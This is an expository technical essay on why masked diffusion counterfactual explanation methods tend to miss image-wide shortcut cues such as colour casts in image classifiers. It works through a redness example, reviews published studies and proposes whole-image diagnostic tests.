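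Other colours and textures belong to the whole image. A badly set camera can give every pixel a yellow cast, and a scanner can add its own contrast, blur or noise to every image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* lists colour casts among the simple signals that networks often use instead of more complex but relevant features. It also mentions networks that appeared to detect cancer but had learned the staining patterns of particular laboratories or scanners. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, cite a network for hip fractures that relied on the type of scanner.

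Image-wide colour and texture cues have no outline for a mask to follow, so they don't fit FastDiME's assumption that shortcuts are local. Weng and colleagues criticise earlier explanation methods for detecting only spatially localized shortcuts, but FastDiME's mask also favours localized shortcuts.

### A classifier that measures average redness

Suppose every pixel has a redness between 0 and 1, and a classifier outputs "yes" when the average over the image reaches 0.50. Every pixel in the factual image has a redness of 0.40, so the output is "no". Adding 0.10 to every pixel flips the prediction. A viewer comparing the two images sees that the whole image has become slightly redder, which is the correct explanation.

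Now let a mask cover a share $a$ of the image. Adding $\delta$ to each pixel inside it raises the average by $a\delta$. The edit has to raise the average by 0.10, but no pixel can gain more than 0.60:

$$a\,\delta \geq 0.10, \qquad \delta \leq 0.60 \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad a \geq \tfrac{1}{6}$$

| Region (share of image) | Redness to add inside | Redness inside afterwards | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
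| 100% | 0.10 | 0.50 | Yes |
| 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 25% | 0.40 | 0.80 | Yes |
| One sixth | 0.60 | 1.00 | Yes |
| 10% | 1.00 | Impossible, because redness stops at 1 | No |

With a region of 25%, the counterfactual shows a bright red patch on a paler background. The new pixels are enough to flip the prediction in this image, but any region above one sixth of the image works, wherever it lies. The classifier's gradient is the same at every pixel, so it gives no reason to prefer one place to another. A viewer would naturally conclude, wrongly, that the classifier looks for a red object, and would probably think that the object's position or shape matters.

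A penalty on distance from the factual image doesn't always prevent this. In an image with $N$ pixels, the absolute changes add up to $0.10N$ for both the global edit and the 25% patch, so the $\ell_1$ penalty in one version of ACE would be the same for both. The squared changes add up to $0.01N$ for the global edit and $0.04N$ for the patch, so an $\ell_2$ penalty would favour the global edit, but only if the method allows changes everywhere.

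### How a diffuse cue becomes a local edit

The size of the region alone can rule out the correct explanation. MaskDiME and RCSB limit the region to a set share of the image, between 5% and 30% in their main experiments before any dilation. For the redness classifier, an edit confined to 10% of the image fails, while one confined to 30% flips the prediction by adding 0.33 to the redness inside the region. The user sees either a failed edit or a red patch, and neither shows that the classifier relies on the average redness of the whole image. These results come from arithmetic, and nobody seems to have measured how often this happens with real classifiers.

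ACE and FastDiME don't fix the area in advance, so they hide a diffuse change mainly when a stronger local change accompanies it.

Heatmaps add a second problem, because a method that has to fill a fixed area will select a location even when none stands out. In the uniform image, all of RCSB's cells have the same score, so the program's sort order determines where the region goes. ECED doesn't fix the area, but it stretches the heatmap to a range of 0 to 1, which makes small differences look large when the heatmap is nearly flat.

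In an ordinary photograph, the region can even land on the wrong thing for a systematic reason. Integrated Gradients, RCSB's default attribution method, multiplies each pixel's difference from a blank image by an average gradient. If the blank image is black and the classifier measures average redness, the size of the attribution at pixel $i$ is

$$|a_i| = \frac{x_i}{N}$$

where $x_i$ is the pixel's redness. The reddest pixels get the highest scores, although every pixel has the same influence on the average.

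Suppose a red apple with a redness of 0.90 fills 20% of a photograph, and the rest has a redness of 0.275. The average is again 0.40. A region covering 20% of the image would land on the apple, where each pixel can gain only 0.10, so the average would reach only 0.42 and the edit would fail. A region of the same size in the background could raise the average to 0.545. The user would see the apple marked as the most important area and might conclude that the classifier relies on the apple but that changing the apple can't change the classifier's decision.

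The third problem is that the generator, an inpainting network, matches the infill to its surroundings. In most photographs the colour cast is the same on both sides of the region's edge, so the infill will tend to take on the existing cast, while the classifier's gradient pushes against it. The intact surroundings help RCSB when the region is a bird's head, but they hinder a change of colour cast. The generator could match the surroundings and still follow the gradient by painting something that is red in normal light, such as a flower, which would make the misleading explanation look more convincing.

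This resistance is inferred from how inpainting networks are trained. To measure it, researchers could guide the same generator towards a redder image with and without a mask, at the same guidance strength, and compare how far the average colour moves.

### Experiments with known cues

No one appears to have published an experiment that adds a tint, blur or texture across whole images and then tests whether a masked diffusion method can find it. The closest evidence comes from heatmaps, simpler edits and one set of tissue images.

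Adebayo and colleagues planted three shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs: a small hospital tag, a pair of vertical stripes, and a background blur. The blur covers a large area, though not the entire picture, and is hard to notice. They added each shortcut to the training images of a single class. A network counted as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images moved more than 85% of predictions to that class. The figure was below 10% for the normal networks they trained for comparison.

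They then compared heatmaps from four attribution methods with an ideal heatmap that marked only the shortcut. The comparison used SSIM, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images. The table shows their results for the tag and Integrated Gradients.

| Images | Network that relies on the tag | Normal network, shown the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47 | 0.41 |
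| Dogs | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dogs, the heatmap marks the tag almost equally well whether or not the network uses the tag. A region based on such a heatmap could therefore cover an irrelevant object. This result is similar to the apple example, but it comes from measurements. It applies only to heatmaps, because Adebayo and colleagues did not generate any counterfactuals.

All four attribution methods did poorly at showing reliance on the blur. TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a concept defined by example images, detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur, even when tested explicitly for blur. Ranking the training images by their influence on a prediction responded to all three shortcuts, but only when somebody knew the shortcut and chose a test image that contained it. The study reports similarity scores and significance tests, not a detection rate that could be compared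 with a flip rate.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts gave classifiers with a shortcut a median rating of 4 if they saw no explanation and 3 if they saw any of the three kinds. A rating of 3 suggests some doubt but not rejection. Among participants who had been warned, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected these classifiers, with a median rating of 2.

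*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation and reaches a more optimistic conclusion, that some may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. But an explanation can differ between a biased and an unbiased network without making clear to a person what the difference means.

*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* (2024) illustrates the difference between locating a cue and identifying it. In one experiment, the researchers gave each class its own background colour by recolouring all completely black pixels. The classifier reached nearly 100% accuracy on both training and test images after a few epochs (passes through the training data). The researchers then selected the whole background as one segment and changed its colour to that of the next class. The predictions changed in a consistent pattern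 that exposed the shortcut. The researchers say that a heatmap would probably have marked the background but could not have shown that its colour mattered.

This region edit worked because the region covered the entire background and the edit changed only colour. A masked diffusion method limited to 10% or 30% of the image could not have made the same change. The developers also knew what they had planted and designed the edit to match, so the experiment doesn't show how easily the method finds an unknown tint.

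A method called SpRAy sorts many heatmaps into groups, which can reveal that a classifier uses different strategies for different images. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that SpRAy had trouble with complex features and with groups that were very rare in the data. A colour cast may add to the difficulty, because tinted and untinted photographs can have similar heatmaps.

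The closest test of masked diffusion methods on an image-wide cue is Bender and colleagues' experiment with tissue images. The shortcut was the hospital, and hospitals stain tissue differently, which affects the colour of the entire image. DiME, which doesn't use a mask, flipped more predictions than either FastDiME or ACE, which do.

The lower flip rates for tissue with masking can't be attributed to the size of the cue, because with the same type of classifier the gap was even wider when the shortcut was a small copyright tag in portraits. A more informative comparison would measure how much each edit shifts the average colour, then apply only that shift to the original image and check how much of the flip remains.

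An existing dataset could provide an easier test. In Ha and Bender's synthetic pictures, the red square covers only 1.6% of the image, and the uniform background varies from black to white. Researchers could train a network to predict the background's brightness instead of the square's redness. They would then know the correct explanation exactly and could check which masked methods find it.

### How much classifiers rely on texture and colour

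How much this blind spot matters depends on how often classifiers use such cues. In an influential study, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2019) tested this in convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters all over an image. They used style transfer to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as the outline of a boat with the texture of a chair. When naming the object, people mostly went by shape, while the networks tended to go by texture.

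Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute this conclusion. They point out that the transferred textures also contained colours and pieces of outline. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape. The texture filled the background as well as the object, so a network that collects evidence from the whole image received far more evidence for the texture class than for the shape class. On this reading, the original test partly measured how much area each cue covered.

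Burgert and colleagues instead removed one kind of information at a time from 800 photographs in 16 everyday categories. They removed colour by converting the images to greyscale and reduced texture with a filter that smooths fine detail but preserves edges. They disrupted shape by cutting each image into a grid and shuffling the pieces, with a 3-by-3 grid for overall shape and 6-by-6 for local shape. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second. The table shows accuracy after each change as a percentage of accuracy on the original images.

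| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP (vision transformer) | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

Shuffling the pieces of an image moves pixels without changing their values, so average colour, overall contrast and the fine texture inside each piece stay the same. Yet the ResNet50 with basic training lost 72% of its accuracy on the 6-by-6 grid, so image-wide colour statistics were evidently not enough for most of its predictions. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape, which is the kind of feature a region edit can show.

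The evidence against texture is weaker, because the filter removed only about half of the texture by their own measurements. They also chose mostly photographs that a ResNet50 had classified with high confidence, and the categories were broad. A colour cast might matter more when distinguishing two similar species.

Results differed for medical and aerial images. Burgert and colleagues trained networks on five medical datasets, and removing colour substantially lowered accuracy on all of them except a set of chest X-rays, which are already grey. On five sets of aerial and satellite images, reducing texture greatly lowered accuracy on every set, and removing colour also lowered it noticeably. Masked edits are therefore more likely to miss the main cue in stained tissue or aerial images than in photographs of animals.

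Converting an image to greyscale removes the colour of the object and the tint of the whole picture together, so it can't show which one a classifier relies on. A skin classifier that fails without colour may have been using the brown of a mole, which is a legitimate sign and fits inside a mask, or the tint of one clinic's camera. Finding out which requires changing them one at a time.

### The case against simply removing the mask

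An unmasked counterfactual could show a colour cast, but the cast might have nothing to do with the classifier. Ha and Bender's unmasked method darkened the whole of one portrait when it was set to lower the predicted age from 20 to 10. They treat this as a failure to keep the edit sparse. It might instead be a real finding, if the network associates dark photographs with children. However, their masked method darkened the same person's skin to raise the predicted age, which complicates that interpretation.

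The two pictures aren't enough to answer the question. Darkening the original portrait in an image editor and running the network on the result would test it directly, much as painting on glasses confirmed the other shortcut.

The darkening may also come from the generator. In the pictures of squares, Ha and Bender's unmasked method changed the background more than the masked one did, although the background was irrelevant to the correct answer. The unmasked method rebuilds the entire picture, which probably explains part of the difference.

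Another argument for masks is that the generator may reproduce correlations in its training data, like the one between pacemakers and enlarged hearts. If samples from one hospital are pinker and more often malignant, a diffusion model trained on them may turn the image pink whenever guidance moves it towards malignancy, even if the classifier ignores the tint. A mask prevents this misleading change, but it could also hide a colour change that does affect the classifier.

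These are good reasons not to treat an unmasked edit as a reliable test for image-wide cues, but they don't make the masked edit any better at finding those cues. Changing the photograph directly avoids both problems because it uses neither a generator nor the classifier's gradient.

### Whole-image tests to run beside a masked edit

The simplest test is to apply one known change to the entire image and run the classifier again. A user can shift the hue, brightness or contrast in small steps, blur the picture, or smooth its texture, and record how the class scores change across a few hundred photographs. The redness classifier's prediction would flip after a shift of 0.10, and its score would rise in proportion to the shift.

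Large changes can disrupt any classifier, so changes should stay within the range found in the dataset. Burgert and colleagues note that their changes can introduce artefacts, such as block edges from shuffling. Testing changes in opposite directions helps detect such damage. If a red tint raises the score for "yes" and a green tint lowers it, the classifier is probably responding to colour, whereas damage is more likely to lower its confidence with either tint.

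For a suspected hospital or scanner signature, the user can give an image from site $A$ the colour statistics of site $B$. With $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of one colour channel, each value $x$ in that channel becomes

$$x' = \mu_B + \frac{\sigma_B}{\sigma_A}\,(x - \mu_A)$$

This changes the tint and contrast but leaves every shape in place. If it flips many predictions, the classifier is using tint or contrast. If it flips few, the classifier may still be using the scanner's noise or sharpness, which the formula hardly changes.

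To test whether a classifier relies on an object's colour or the colour of the whole image, the user can outline the object with a segmentation model and apply the same colour shift to the background alone, the object alone, and both. If the background covers 75% of the uniform image in the redness example, adding 0.10 to the background raises the average redness by 0.075, and adding it to the object raises the average by 0.025. Neither change flips the prediction, so the user needs to record the classifier's scores as well as flips. Effects proportional to area suggest that the classifier uses an image-wide average, while a classifier that relies on the object's colour would respond little to the background.

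The user can also check the local explanation by dividing the image into equal squares, tinting one at a time by the same amount, and comparing the changes in score. For the redness classifier, the changes would all be equal, and doubling the tinted area would halve the tint needed to flip the prediction. If a few squares on the bird's head produced most of the effect, the local explanation would be much more credible.

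The same sweep with a guided sampler could clarify why random masks flipped most predictions in RCSB's tests. The sky inside those masks hardly changed. The edits may have flipped the predictions by changing the animal, but an inpainter that matches the infill to its surroundings would also leave the sky mostly unchanged. Sobieski and colleagues did not report flip rates for regions that contain only background. If editing those regions rarely flipped the prediction, an image-wide cue would be a less likely explanation, although the inpainter could also cause the failures by keeping the infill close to its surroundings.

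Shuffling pieces of an image can help identify a statistic that doesn't depend on layout. The redness classifier would produce the same output for a photograph and for its shuffled pieces. If a real classifier still distinguishes two classes after fine shuffling but fails when the colour is removed, it probably relies on colour rather than the arrangement of objects.

None of these tests requires the user to suspect a particular shortcut. The list of brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and sharpness is short, so a program can try all of them on every classifier. This is a practical advantage over the explanations in Adebayo and colleagues' study, which mostly failed when people didn't know what to look for.

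A scanner's noise pattern may not match any item on that list. If the images have scanner labels, the user could adapt FastDiME's shortcut test by training its guiding classifier to recognise the scanner and switching off the mask so that the edit can change the whole image. The diagnostic classifier's response would then show whether the noise pattern affects its prediction. As with pacemakers, the user would have to check that the generator had not also changed signs of the disease.
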